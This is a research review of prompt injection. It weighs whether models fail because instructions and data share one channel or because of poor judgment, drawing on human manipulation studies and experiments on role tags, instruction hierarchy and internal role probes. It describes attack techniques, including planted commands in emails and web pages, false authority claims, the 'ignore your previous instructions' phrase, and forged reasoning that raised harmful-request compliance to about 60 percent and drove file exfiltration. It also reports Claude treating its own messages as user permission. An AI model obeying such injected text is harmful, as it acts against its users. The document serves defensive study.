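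Agents constantly meet third-party instructions that they need to follow. *RAISED* (2026) describes a site that asks visitors to enter a code emailed to them. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agent defenses, includes a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first, and asserts that most third-party instructions are similarly benign. Earlier benchmarks contained few helpful instructions, so a defense could appear secure by forcing the agent to stick to its first plan. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) points out that useful and harmful instructions can also occur in the same document, yet existing defenses almost always reject all outside instructions.

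The login example is weaker than it looks, because a user who asks her assistant to buy shoes has already authorized the ordinary steps of buying them, and the assistant only learns from the page what those steps are. This argument is less convincing when the user leaves the goal vague and the agent has to discover what to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that a ban on following instructions in data may be too restrictive for agents that learn to use an unfamiliar programming interface from a web page or follow links they find there. Yet it also calls separating instructions from data a key research problem and says that separation, if attainable, could deal with a large class of attacks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise expects separation to remove many injections but not to solve the problem fully.

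Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, base a new definition on this objection. They criticize definitions that count any prompt inside data as an injection, because the same instruction to delete a file could be part of a cleanup the user wants or an attempt to destroy her work. In their definition, an indirect injection occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthorized source *and* the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. Logging in at the checkout serves that task, so it isn't an injection even if the shop's website has no authority to instruct the agent.

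Applying this definition requires knowing which text caused the agent's action, where that text came from and what the user wanted to achieve. Siu and colleagues describe ideal functions that would supply these answers, but acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist in practice. This context-based definition therefore depends on tracing an action to a piece of text and that text to its source, which is also what advocates of the channel view want to make possible.

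### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take their account of context from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity. Nissenbaum holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. A patient can properly tell her doctor about an illness, but the doctor can't properly pass the same facts to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each flow, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to actions by treating an action as a flow from whoever requests it, through the agent, to whoever it affects.

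| Parameter | What the agent has to find out | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The person named on the email, or an impostor |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action? | The expenses system and whoever it pays |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The employer, whose money it is, and the traveller |
| Information type | What action or data does the request involve? | A payment, which is more than a summary |
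| Transmission principle | Under what authority may it happen? | The user's delegation, which covers only approved refunds |

A source label identifies only who wrote a message, and authority for one request in it doesn't extend to the others. Suppose a colleague asks the assistant to open an internal ticket and to confirm a deal with a supplier, but the user has delegated only the first. Both requests have the same author, so the assistant has to check each one against what the user delegated.

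Even an agent that gets all five parameters right must decide whether the action is legitimate. In Nissenbaum's theory, that depends on the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context, because an established norm may not be worth keeping in every new situation. Attackers can exploit this judgment too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that urges the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the firm may lose the account. If that is true, confirming would serve the user.

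They argue that many attacks that look unrelated work by supplying a false value for one of the parameters. Text that imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and an instruction to ignore previous prompts asserts an authority that its author doesn't have. The first example is convincing, but the second is a stretch because a bare command to ignore earlier instructions doesn't include any claim about who authorized it or give a reader any reason to comply. A model that complies may simply have followed the latest instruction in the sequence, which would fit the channel view, rather than misjudged the context. Contextual integrity explains more when the attacker gives the model a reason, as in the refund email.

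### When the evidence is missing

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude from their theory that no fixed policy can stop every attack based on false claims without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always claim whatever would make the action appropriate if it were true. For example, allowing payment on an emailed approval would let dishonest colleagues get paid, but forbidding it would block honest ones. Their argument is informal, with a short proof of the part that can be expressed mathematically.

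The proof compares two situations. In one, the department head approved the refund. In the other, an attacker made the approval up. The email, the assistant's memory and the results of any checks are identical in both, so the assistant must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. Therefore

probability of paying the false claim + probability of blocking the true one = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of these probabilities is a half or more. An assistant that pays nine times out of ten will pay 90 percent of the false claims that look exactly like true ones and block 10 percent of the true ones. Separation involves the same trade-off. A system that never lets an email influence a payment has *p* = 0, so it pays no false claims but blocks every true one.

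The sum applies only to pairs of situations that the agent can't tell apart, so it doesn't mean that half of all decisions will be wrong. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved that such pairs exist in every deployment. Whether a deployment has such pairs depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. They expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

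This is also a serious problem for the judgment view. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that prompt injection is becoming a judgment problem, but their theorem applies to every policy, including a perfect judge's. An experienced clerk with the same email and nothing else to go on would face the same choice of *p*. Better judgment can't supply the missing evidence, so poor judgment isn't the cause when an assistant pays a false claim that nobody in its position could have detected.

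Judgment still matters when evidence is limited, because *p* has to be chosen sensibly. Suppose a false refund costs the employer $200 and blocking an honest claim costs $5 in lost time through delay. If one claim in a hundred is false, paying without a check loses $2 per claim on average and blocking loses $4.95, so it makes sense to pay. If one in twenty is false, paying loses $10 and blocking loses $4.75, so it makes sense to block. An assistant that judges the stakes and the fraud rate well will lose much less than one that doesn't, though both will make mistakes. The assistant also has to allow for attackers who notice that it pays and send more false claims.

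The assistant can also gather more evidence. If it asks the department head, as the drive-through worker asks her boss, and receives a reliable answer, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. Asking takes up the time of the people the assistant is meant to save from work, so it has to judge which claims are worth checking. Each method of checking also covers only some claims. A cryptographic signature, for example, would confirm only who sent the email.

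Good evidence often comes through a protected channel. An approval recorded in the expenses system, where only the department head can enter it, is better evidence than any sentence in an email. In *Claude mixes up*, Dwyer describes the harm that a wrong record of the source can do. Claude sometimes attributed its own messages to the user and treated them as permission, then insisted that the user had said so. Dwyer suspects that the surrounding software labelled the messages wrongly. If he is right, the model was misinformed about who was speaking, and better judgment about whom to obey would have helped little.

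### Predictions of the judgment view

If poor judgment is the main cause, more capable models should be harder to fool even when all their text arrives in one sequence, whereas advocates of the channel view expect little improvement from capability alone. If judgment is the main cause, teaching a model to work out what its user has delegated should also help more than teaching it to recognize a list of attacks, and the benefit should extend to attacks it has never seen.

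Researchers could learn more about this by varying how much a single model can reason, or how much it knows about its user's wishes. Simply comparing old and new models can't test it, because developers also train newer models specifically against prompt injection. Schneier and Raghavan, who support the view, don't share OpenAI's confidence about the result. They say they don't know whether models will get better at moving between contexts as they become more sophisticated.

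The view also predicts that attackers will move from commands to false claims, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect to happen as models learn to resist the familiar patterns. They add that longer memories will help agents check claims but will also give attackers a new target, since someone who shapes an agent's early dealings with a user can influence what it later treats as normal. The channel view predicts a similar move once developers have separated instructions from data, so the move supports the judgment view only if it happens without that separation, as OpenAI reports. If meaningless strings of characters, which can't be persuasive lies, continued to defeat the most capable models, that would count against the judgment view.

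The judgment view's most distinctive prediction is that many attacks will still succeed when sources are correctly labeled. To test this, an experimenter could label each passage truthfully, make sure the model can read the labels, and count the attacks that succeed. Some of these would rely on false claims that no one could have checked, so their success wouldn't show whether the model's judgment was poor. The evidence for the view would be the attacks that succeeded even though the label, the user's request and the rest of the evidence gave the model enough reason to refuse.

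## Whether people resist manipulation through judgment alone

The main evidence for the judgment view comes from people, on the assumption that they receive everything in one stream and that judgment is what protects them from manipulation.

### How people know where words came from

A worker reads emails from her manager and from strangers on the same screen, and her eyesight doesn't mark the manager's words as orders. In this sense, people have no channel reserved for commands. But when the manager speaks to her, she also sees his face and hears his voice, cues that a language model doesn't get from its single sequence of text.

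Psychologists call the process of working out where a thought or memory came from source monitoring. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out the framework that most later research uses. In this framework, people infer a memory's source from its qualities rather than simply looking it up, because they can remember an event without remembering who spoke or whether they dreamed it. According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, a memory of something a colleague explained typically contains more sights and sounds, while a memory of one's own plan contains more traces of the thinking that produced it.

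People often fail to work out where a memory came from. In two examples from an encyclopedia entry on *Source Monitoring*, people tell a joke to the person they heard it from, or can't remember whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, people seem to store most of their beliefs without any source tag and work out the source later if they need it. They also guess the source from the content. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone who decides that she must have read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Ye and colleagues report something similar in language models, which often identify a passage's source by how it sounds instead of by its role tag.

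People make more of these mistakes when they pay little attention or when the sources are very similar, as *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* explains. The sources in a model's input are very similar because they all arrive as text.

This research is about memory, however. A clerk usually knows who is talking to her at the time, but a week later she may remember that somebody approved the refund and forget who it was. The premise that people receive everything in a single stream is therefore about half right. They have no channel reserved for commands, but they get much better evidence about who is speaking than a string of tokens provides, and they forget part of it over time.

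### Understanding a request without accepting it

People can also understand a request perfectly and still refuse it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, build a theory on this difference between understanding a speaker and thinking or acting as he wants. They argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, that guard against being misinformed by others. Someone who makes a request usually claims enough authority to expect compliance, and the listener can reject that claim.

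Some psychologists think people believe first and check later. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people who hear a statement may start working out what the speaker means and assessing whether to trust him at the same time.

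If they are right, people separate understanding from obeying without having a separate input for each, as the judgment view requires. But the paper is a review that proposes a topic for study, and most of its evidence concerns whether people believe statements, not whether they follow orders.

The theory also explains how people limit trust to particular subjects. A reliable informant has to be competent and well-meaning, and someone can be both on one topic but not on another. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who can be trusted about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. An assistant needs the same skill to see that a colleague may open a support ticket but not confirm a deal. People develop this skill early, since three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, and by age four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will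 say something false.

### Faces, memory and someone to ask

People rely on much more than judgment to resist manipulation. Faces and voices are the most obvious help, though they reveal less about honesty than people tend to think. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and rated how trustworthy each person was. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that people judge trustworthiness quickly, but research on lie detection suggests that they often get it wrong. Even trained people are bad at spotting liars from their behavior, including three-year-old liars. Faces and voices are more useful for recognizing people we already know.

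Lasting memory makes that recognition valuable. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has raised false alarms before. Sperber and colleagues think the monkeys probably just treat that individual's calls as noise, rather than weighing up the message and rejecting it. So an animal that recognises a caller and remembers its record can protect itself from false alarms with hardly any judgment. Among people, being remembered also discourages lying, because anyone who lies to the same colleagues every week will damage his reputation, a risk that a stranger who sends one email doesn't face.

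People can also check what they are told by calling back on a number they know or asking a superior. These checks lie outside a person's own judgment, but the person has to decide when to use them. An experiment with AI agents shows how much can depend on this decision. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios*, human-written scams succeeded 84.3 percent of the time against Qwen3-8B, a small model. The difficulty depended partly on how far the agent could verify what it was told. The scams succeeded 94.9 percent of the time at the hardest level and still succeeded 72.5 percent of the time at the easiest, where the scammer knew little and the agent could verify everything. Being able to check helped the model little because it rarely checked well.

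### Nurses, managers and a voice on the telephone

Someone who takes a phone call from a stranger can't see the caller's face or recognize the caller from memory. In 1966 Hofling and four colleagues published an experiment that put nurses in this position. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr. Smith phoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for Astroten, a drug the researchers had made up, and give a patient 20 milligrams. The label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, 21 of the 22 nurses would have given the drug without hesitation.

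Each nurse had good reason to refuse, since she didn't know the caller and could read the dose limit on the label. By the judgment view's standard for models, obeying was a failure of judgment. But according to the textbook, obedience can become virtually automatic once it is routine. If so, the nurses treated a doctor's telephone orders almost as a command channel, carrying out whatever they were told, and anyone who sounded like a doctor could use it. Verifying the caller's identity would have kept an impostor out, but it wouldn't have protected the patient from a real doctor who ordered twice the safe dose.

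According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, the experiment also compared what nurses wrote about such situations with what they did. People's written answers are not a reliable guide to how they will act, and the same is true of a chatbot's answer about the drive-through.

Rank and Jacobson failed to replicate Hofling's result in 1977, when they used a drug that the nurses knew. According to Simply Psychology, they believed that nurses who understood the effects of an overdose could more easily justify defying the doctor. This supports the judgment view, because the nurses' knowledge of the drug seems to have protected patients when the telephone channel offered no protection. The support is modest because the studies were more than a decade apart, and nurses might have become less deferential in the meantime.

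The false policeman who telephoned fast-food managers exploited the same weakness. He kept them on the line for a long time, and Schneier and Raghavan note that successful con artists often change the victim's sense of the situation gradually. An employee who checked with her manager would have been asking someone already under the caller's influence.

Schneier and Raghavan also imagine visitors who try to get the cash drawer by claiming to be auditors or by arriving with a camera crew. They give these tricks only a slim chance and write that most people can spot a scam most of the time. Phishing tests broadly support this. In controlled simulations, about 9 to 20 percent of people fall for the fake email, according to figures collected in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026). At those rates, an attacker who emailed everyone at a company of a thousand people would still fool about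 90 to 200 of them.

Real attackers succeed often enough to do serious damage. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a 2025 Verizon report in which social engineering was the second most common pattern of data breach, at 17 percent, and IBM's 2024 estimate that such a breach costs $4.77 million on average. Neither figure shows how well people resist, because neither includes the attempts that employees ignored.

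*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* contrasts human failure rates of 9 to 20 percent with a rate above 97 percent for AI email agents. The comparison is unfair to the agents because the human figures come from ordinary simulations, while the 97 percent comes from setups that the researchers had optimised to make the agents fail. The messages were also different.

### People and agents on the same pages

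Research on dark patterns offers fairer comparisons. Dark patterns are web designs that trick visitors into doing something they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for expensive delivery. Two studies gave people and agents the same tasks on the same kinds of pages and told neither group about the tricks.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) has 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. It recruited 200 people and tested six agents, running each agent ten times on every task. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) used software to add tricks to 55 live consumer websites while people or agents were using them. Its 29 participants were young and well educated and shopped online every week, and 25 of them believed the tricks belonged to the websites.

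| Pages | People | Agents | People misled | Agents misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sites (Cuvin and colleagues) | 200 across both sets | 6 | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
| Saved real sites (Cuvin and colleagues) | 200 across both sets | 6 | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| Live sites with added tricks (Guo and colleagues) | 29 | 5 | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |

The tricks misled people about a third of the time in both studies. They misled agents about as often as people in one study and much more often in the other, even though the studies shared some models. For GPT-5, the rate was 70.8 percent on the artificial sites and 31.7 percent on the live ones. The gap between people and agents therefore can't be a fixed property of the models.

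The way Cuvin and colleagues made their artificial pages may explain part of the difference. They had an agent attempt each page, then used the results to revise the page and make the trick harder to resist, which could have tailored the pages to agents' weaknesses. But agents did nearly as badly on the saved real sites. The tasks and the software around the models also differed.

How well agents and people resist false claims of popularity may depend on the task. On the artificial sites, these claims misled GPT-5 in 88.6 percent of attempts and people in 17.7 percent. On the live sites, GPT-5 and people each avoided them more than 90 percent of the time. In the example from the live sites, the claim promotes a free trial, which an agent can decline. Such a claim is harder to ignore when the user wants the best product and leaves the agent to decide what "best" means. Cuvin and colleagues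 asked an agent to buy the best air fryer and showed it a pop-up warning that one model would soon be gone. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another fryer. With a large one, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of a worthwhile product and bought the promoted fryer.

Schneier and Raghavan write that false urgency and appeals to groupthink wouldn't fool a third-grader. In Cuvin and colleagues' test, urgency misled adults in 22.7 percent of attempts.

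Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate, which would contradict a central prediction of the judgment view. As the Qwen-2.5 VL model grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the share of successful tricks rose from 38.5 to 73.7 percent. However, the smallest version completed only 11.7 percent of its tasks and the largest 38.6 percent, and an agent that fails before checkout never encounters a trick placed there. Across 88 scenarios in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), the two agents most susceptible to the tricks, at 72.3 and 69.3 percent, were also among the best at completing tasks. Skill at using websites could therefore account for much of the trend. Still, the results give no sign that capability alone brings resistance, at least in models from 2025 or earlier.

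Some failures had little to do with judgment. Guo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 46.7 percent of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons when it ran in a program called Browser Use, and 83.9 percent when it ran in Anthropic's own program. Browser Use outlines the buttons on a page for the model, and in some cases its outline left out the small word "Advertisement" above the button. With pop-ups, the model did better in Browser Use, avoiding 93.1 percent against 65.5 percent in Anthropic's program, perhaps because Browser Use also gives it the page's underlying elements, including a close button that is hard to see in a picture. The samples were small, and no difference between two agents on a single kind of trick was statistically significant after correction. If the explanation holds, the same model did better or worse depending on what evidence it received.

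Similar failure rates can also have different causes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 kinds of dark pattern and found that people fell for them because of mental shortcuts and habit. Agents often didn't recognise the trick, and when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. Human supervision helped agents avoid more tricks, but it narrowed the supervisors' attention and tired them. Several of Guo and colleagues' participants said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex without reading them, which works against an obvious advertisement but not against a sentence with a double negative.

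All these designs were made to deceive people, and few resemble a planted command. A customer who found "ignore your previous instructions" in a product description would probably think the shop had made a mistake. So the comparisons leave out the attack on which people have their clearest advantage, and test the channel view only indirectly.

### The objection that the comparison misleads

In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering on the web, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called this comparison misleading. The article argues that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the architecture of language models. Users can learn to recognise phishing, but only OpenAI can repair its model.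 The comparison therefore shifts responsibility to users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

The point about responsibility holds whichever view is right, because a company that sells an easily fooled assistant is answerable for it even if the cause is poor judgment. The point about the cause is weaker, since it assumes the channel view instead of arguing for it. AI agents can be trained too. The Decoder itself reports that OpenAI trained its browser agent against an automated attacker. Before the update, a planted email could make the agent send the user's resignation to her chief executive when she had only asked for an out-of-office reply. Afterwards, the agent noticed the attempt and asked her what to do.

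A more careful version of the objection is that a model's situation differs from a clerk's. A company's clerks are different people, but its agents may be thousands of copies of one model, so a text that fools one copy is likely to fool many others. This weakens any check that relies on a second opinion. If two clerks each fall for a false claim one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only one time in a hundred. Two copies of a model with the same error rate might make the same mistakes, in which case both would approve it one time in ten.

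Attackers can also try repeatedly with little effort. OpenAI's automated attacker sends each draft attack to a simulator, receives a full record of the target's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft. A con artist can't rehearse on a copy of his victim and read her thoughts. A clerk who turned away a suspicious caller in the morning will also be on her guard in the afternoon, but a model without a record of the first attempt will treat the second as new. The clerk could also lose her job over a mistake, while the model has no comparable stake.

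Defenders of the judgment view can reply that these differences change the scale of the damage but not its cause. If a lie fools one clerk, hiring a thousand identical clerks will multiply the losses but won't change why she believed it. This is a fair reply about copies and about attempts that take little effort. Copying also helps defend against manipulation, since a developer can give an improved model to every customer at once, while a company has to train its employees one at a time.

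The reply is less convincing about memory and personal stake, because either can determine whether a single attempt succeeds. The clerk's memory gives her evidence that the model lacks, and fear for her job gives her a reason to check further. Software can supply a record of past attempts, and training can reward caution, so neither difference has to be permanent. But neither difference is a missing channel, and memory, at least, is not simply judgment.

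### Which view the human case supports

People are useful and reasonably safe without a channel reserved for commands, which counts against any version of the channel view that treats separation as indispensable. It doesn't show that the judgment view's remedy would work, because people seldom rely on judgment alone. In Hofling's study, nurses took a phone order for an unfamiliar drug from a caller they couldn't see and had never dealt with, and all but one were ready to give an overdose.

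The same facts give the channel view some support. A familiar voice, like a role tag, identifies the speaker whatever he says, and people are worse at resisting manipulation when they lose such cues. But a clerk who recognises her colleague's voice still has to judge whether to do what he asks. Human experience therefore supports giving a model better evidence about who is speaking, which both views can accept, more than it supports a channel whose contents the model must always obey or always treat as data.

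Evidence about people also cannot settle why models fail. On Guo and colleagues' websites, people and agents fell for the same tricks at nearly the same rate, but Tang and colleagues found that people and agents can fail for different reasons. To find the cause, researchers have to change what a model receives or how its developers train it, then measure how the change affects the attacks' success rate.

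## Whether models can tell who is speaking

An assistant that carries out a command planted in an email may have mistaken the outsider's words for the user's, or it may have recognized their source and obeyed anyway. Advocates of the channel view expect models to confuse the two sources, because they think nothing in the token stream marks a source firmly enough. Supporters of the judgment view expect that models often identify the source correctly and still obey. The earliest experiments on this question examined only what models wrote.

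### Moving a request from the instruction to the data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, a paper they first posted in 2024, define separation in a way that outsiders can test. They treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction and some data. Take a task *s*, a passage of data *d*, and a short extra request *x* that could go with either. A model that keeps the two apart should carry out *x* when it is part of the instruction and only process it when it is part of the data, so moving it should change the output a great deal. The separation score is the average size of that change:

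sep(*g*) = average of D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

D can be any measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A model that just joins its two inputs receives the same text both times, so it scores 0.

Real models have too many possible outputs to compute this directly, so the test checks for a single telltale word. In one example, the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the extra request is to say what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in an analysis of the passage, so if it does, the model has answered the question. The score is the share of requests the model answers when they are in the instruction but leaves unanswered when they are in the data. If a model answers 80 requests in the instruction and still answers 60 of them in the data, its score is 20 out of 80, or 25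 percent.

Zverev and colleagues wrote 9,160 such tests and ran them on nine models, with the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Scores ranged from 13 to 73 percent. More capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8 percent and the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6 percent, perhaps because weaker models often couldn't manage two tasks at once.

These scores overstate the problem. Developers train models to answer users, so a question in a user's message normally deserves an answer. When Zverev and colleagues told GPT-4 which block was data and not to follow any instructions in it, its score rose to 95.3 percent. It could evidently find the boundary when told that it mattered. However, GPT-4 had helped write the tests, which may have given it an advantage, and it still answered hundreds of requests that it should not have. Better prompts helped the seven smaller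 models less, raising their average score from 37.5 to 52.6 percent. Further training raised it to 95.5 percent, but the models then answered only half of the requests that were properly part of the instruction, down from 68 percent.

### When system text loses to user text

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow system text over user text, as the instruction hierarchy requires. They gave six models pairs of contradictory formatting rules. For example, the system text required at least ten sentences, and the user asked for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. When given only one such rule, the models followed it 75 to 91 percent of the time. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system's rule 9.6 to 45.8 percent of the time, with a small Qwen model lowest and GPT-4o mini highest. They seldom mentioned the contradiction.

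Geng and colleagues then numbered the two rules and added a sentence about which one should take priority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 20.3 percent to 76.8 percent with that sentence in the system text and to 77.7 percent with it in the user's message. So the model could rank two instructions, but it followed a ranking given in a sentence much more readily than one given by a tag. This is bad for security because attackers can write sentences but not tags.

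Training on roles might fix this. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined what such training teaches. A model that resists attacks after training may have learned to tell roles apart, or it may have memorised what attacks look like. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these because they always put the hostile text in the less trusted role. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on examples built to teach the hierarchy, then tested it with an order to disregard the system's restrictions, placed sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system text. Only the developer is entitled to lift those restrictions. The trained model refused 99.8 percent of the time when the order came from the user and 99.2 percent when it came from the system. Before the training, the figures were 100 and 74 percent. The training had made the model less sensitive to roles, so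 that it refused the order almost every time in either position.

Wang and colleagues next trained Llama 3 8B on harmless examples only, so that it had no attacks to memorise. In one example, the system text asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message is "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than discuss immortality. After training, the model was much better at resisting attacks, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user roles, because it had learned which types of task to carry out regardless of who set them.

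Adding swapped examples to the training removed that shortcut but exposed another. The model passed a simple password test every time, but its success rate fell below 50 percent when Wang and colleagues put a few harmless sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction. Inserting blank tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. The model had learned to give special weight to whatever was nearest the start of the text, which in its training was always the system's instruction. Wang and colleagues suspect that role tags are too weak a signal, so the model learns to rely on anything else that correlates with the role.

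### Why the output can't settle it

All these experiments show that roles often fail to control behavior, but they don't show why, a point Ye and colleagues make about the whole line of research. If a model gives the same answer whether a sentence has a system tag or a user tag, it may not have detected the difference, or it may have detected it and given it no weight.

A small demonstration makes it plausible that a model can obey injected text even when it can tell that text apart from the user's instruction. In *Prompt injection is not about segmentation*, a newsletter writer who signs as Przemek asks a model to check the grammar of a message enclosed in triple quotation marks. Partway through, the message includes an instruction to tell a joke about pirates instead, and the model tells the joke. He then shows a model the same input and asks it to mark which part is the user's instruction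 and which part is data, and it marks them correctly. He concludes that the difficulty is in steering the model to act on the user's instruction, not in finding it.

The demonstration is weaker than it looks, because a model that can sort a text into parts when asked may not do so while checking grammar. Similarly, a chatbot can say that a drive-through worker shouldn't hand over the cash and still hand it over when put in the worker's place. The planted request was also written as if it came from the user after he had changed his mind, so a model that followed it might have been wrong about who was speaking.

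*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examines the internals of Llama 3.1 8B when it receives conflicting instructions. It compares conflicts between system and user text with conflicts inside a single user message, where one instruction is said to have the support of most professionals. For each conflict, Zeng measured how strongly the two instructions pushed the model towards the first word of its reply. They pushed in opposite directions in 25.6 percent of the conflicts between system and user, and in 16.4 percent of those about majority support. In those cases, the system's instruction won only about 11 percent of the time, while the instruction with supposed majority support won 72 percent of the time. Zeng takes this to mean that the model detects the conflict between roles but doesn't resolve it in the system's favor.

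That could happen in a model that identifies who is in charge but obeys someone else. It would also happen in a model that doesn't register who wrote either instruction, because contradictory instructions conflict whatever their source. Researchers therefore have to measure directly whether a model registers the source.

### Reading the role inside the model

Ye and colleagues built role probes for this purpose. These are simple classifiers that predict a token's role from a model's internal states. To train them, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five sets of tags: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its final answer. The words were identical under all five, so the probe could distinguish the copies only by the tags' effect on those states. In real conversations, text inside user tags also tends to sound like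 a user, so it would be unclear whether a probe trained on them had picked up the tags or the style. For each token in a new text, the probe gives the probability of each role, and the researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness".

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open models. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning. The average was still 83 percent after they deleted every tag, which should have left the probe with nothing to detect. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the probe gave the same reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning and 2 percent of being user text.

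Indirect injections usually involve a different mismatch, where text inside a tool tag sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues measured how four models represented users' words from 200 real conversations, first under the correct tags and then under tool tags.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Probability of the tool role under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
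| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness dropped by between 3 and 12 points under tool tags, but it would have dropped to nearly zero if the tags determined it. Ye and colleagues conclude that text with a user tag and text that merely sounds like a user's activate the same feature in these models, and that style activates it more strongly than the tag does. They call this role confusion.

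How strongly a model reads text as system text depends on the text's position, as Wang and colleagues had found. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from their conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a properly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, the untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100 percent on the system role, while the real system prompt scored about 5 percent. They also took 160 of Geng and colleagues' contradictory prompts and used the balance between the system and user scores to predict when the model would follow the user's rule. The prediction scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confusion about roles therefore accounts for part of that failure, but much of it could have other causes.

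Role confusion might also explain why Claude has sometimes treated its own messages as the user's permission. Dwyer suspected that the surrounding software had labelled those messages wrongly. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a less formal account of the same research, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) suggest that Claude writes something that sounds like a user and later mistakes it for the user's message. Correct labels would fix the problem Dwyer suspected but would not stop Claude from making this mistake.

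### From confusion to successful attacks

A model's internal mistake about who is speaking matters only if it changes what the model does. Ye and colleagues tested this with forged reasoning, which is text written to look like the model's own private reasoning. Models normally act on their own conclusions without rechecking them, since the reasoning would otherwise be pointless, so they would act on a successful forgery in the same way.

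Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4 percent of a standard set of 313 harmful requests, but with about 60 percent when the message included forged reasoning. Absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60 versus 63 percent). When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite the forgeries in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. A model that recognised the text as a stranger's and judged it by its content should have treated both versions in much the same way.

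This was a jailbreak, so it shows confusion about whose thoughts the text contained, not obedience to an outsider. Ye and colleagues also hid forged reasoning in web pages that an agent had to summarise, together with a command to send out a private file. The command alone succeeded at most 2 percent of the time with most models, but 26 percent of the time with gpt-oss-20b. With the forged reasoning added, it succeeded 56 to 70 percent of the time.

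Their most direct test of ordinary prompt injection, which used no forged reasoning, placed the same planted command in 212 different wrappers. Some wrappers explicitly stated that the text came from the user or from a tool, and others gave no source. In 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, they measured the Userness of the command before the agent reacted to it. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of trials in the lowest-Userness group and 70 percent in the highest. Wrappers that named the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent by Userness, so the claim of user authorship in a stranger's web page had shifted the agent's internal states towards the user role.

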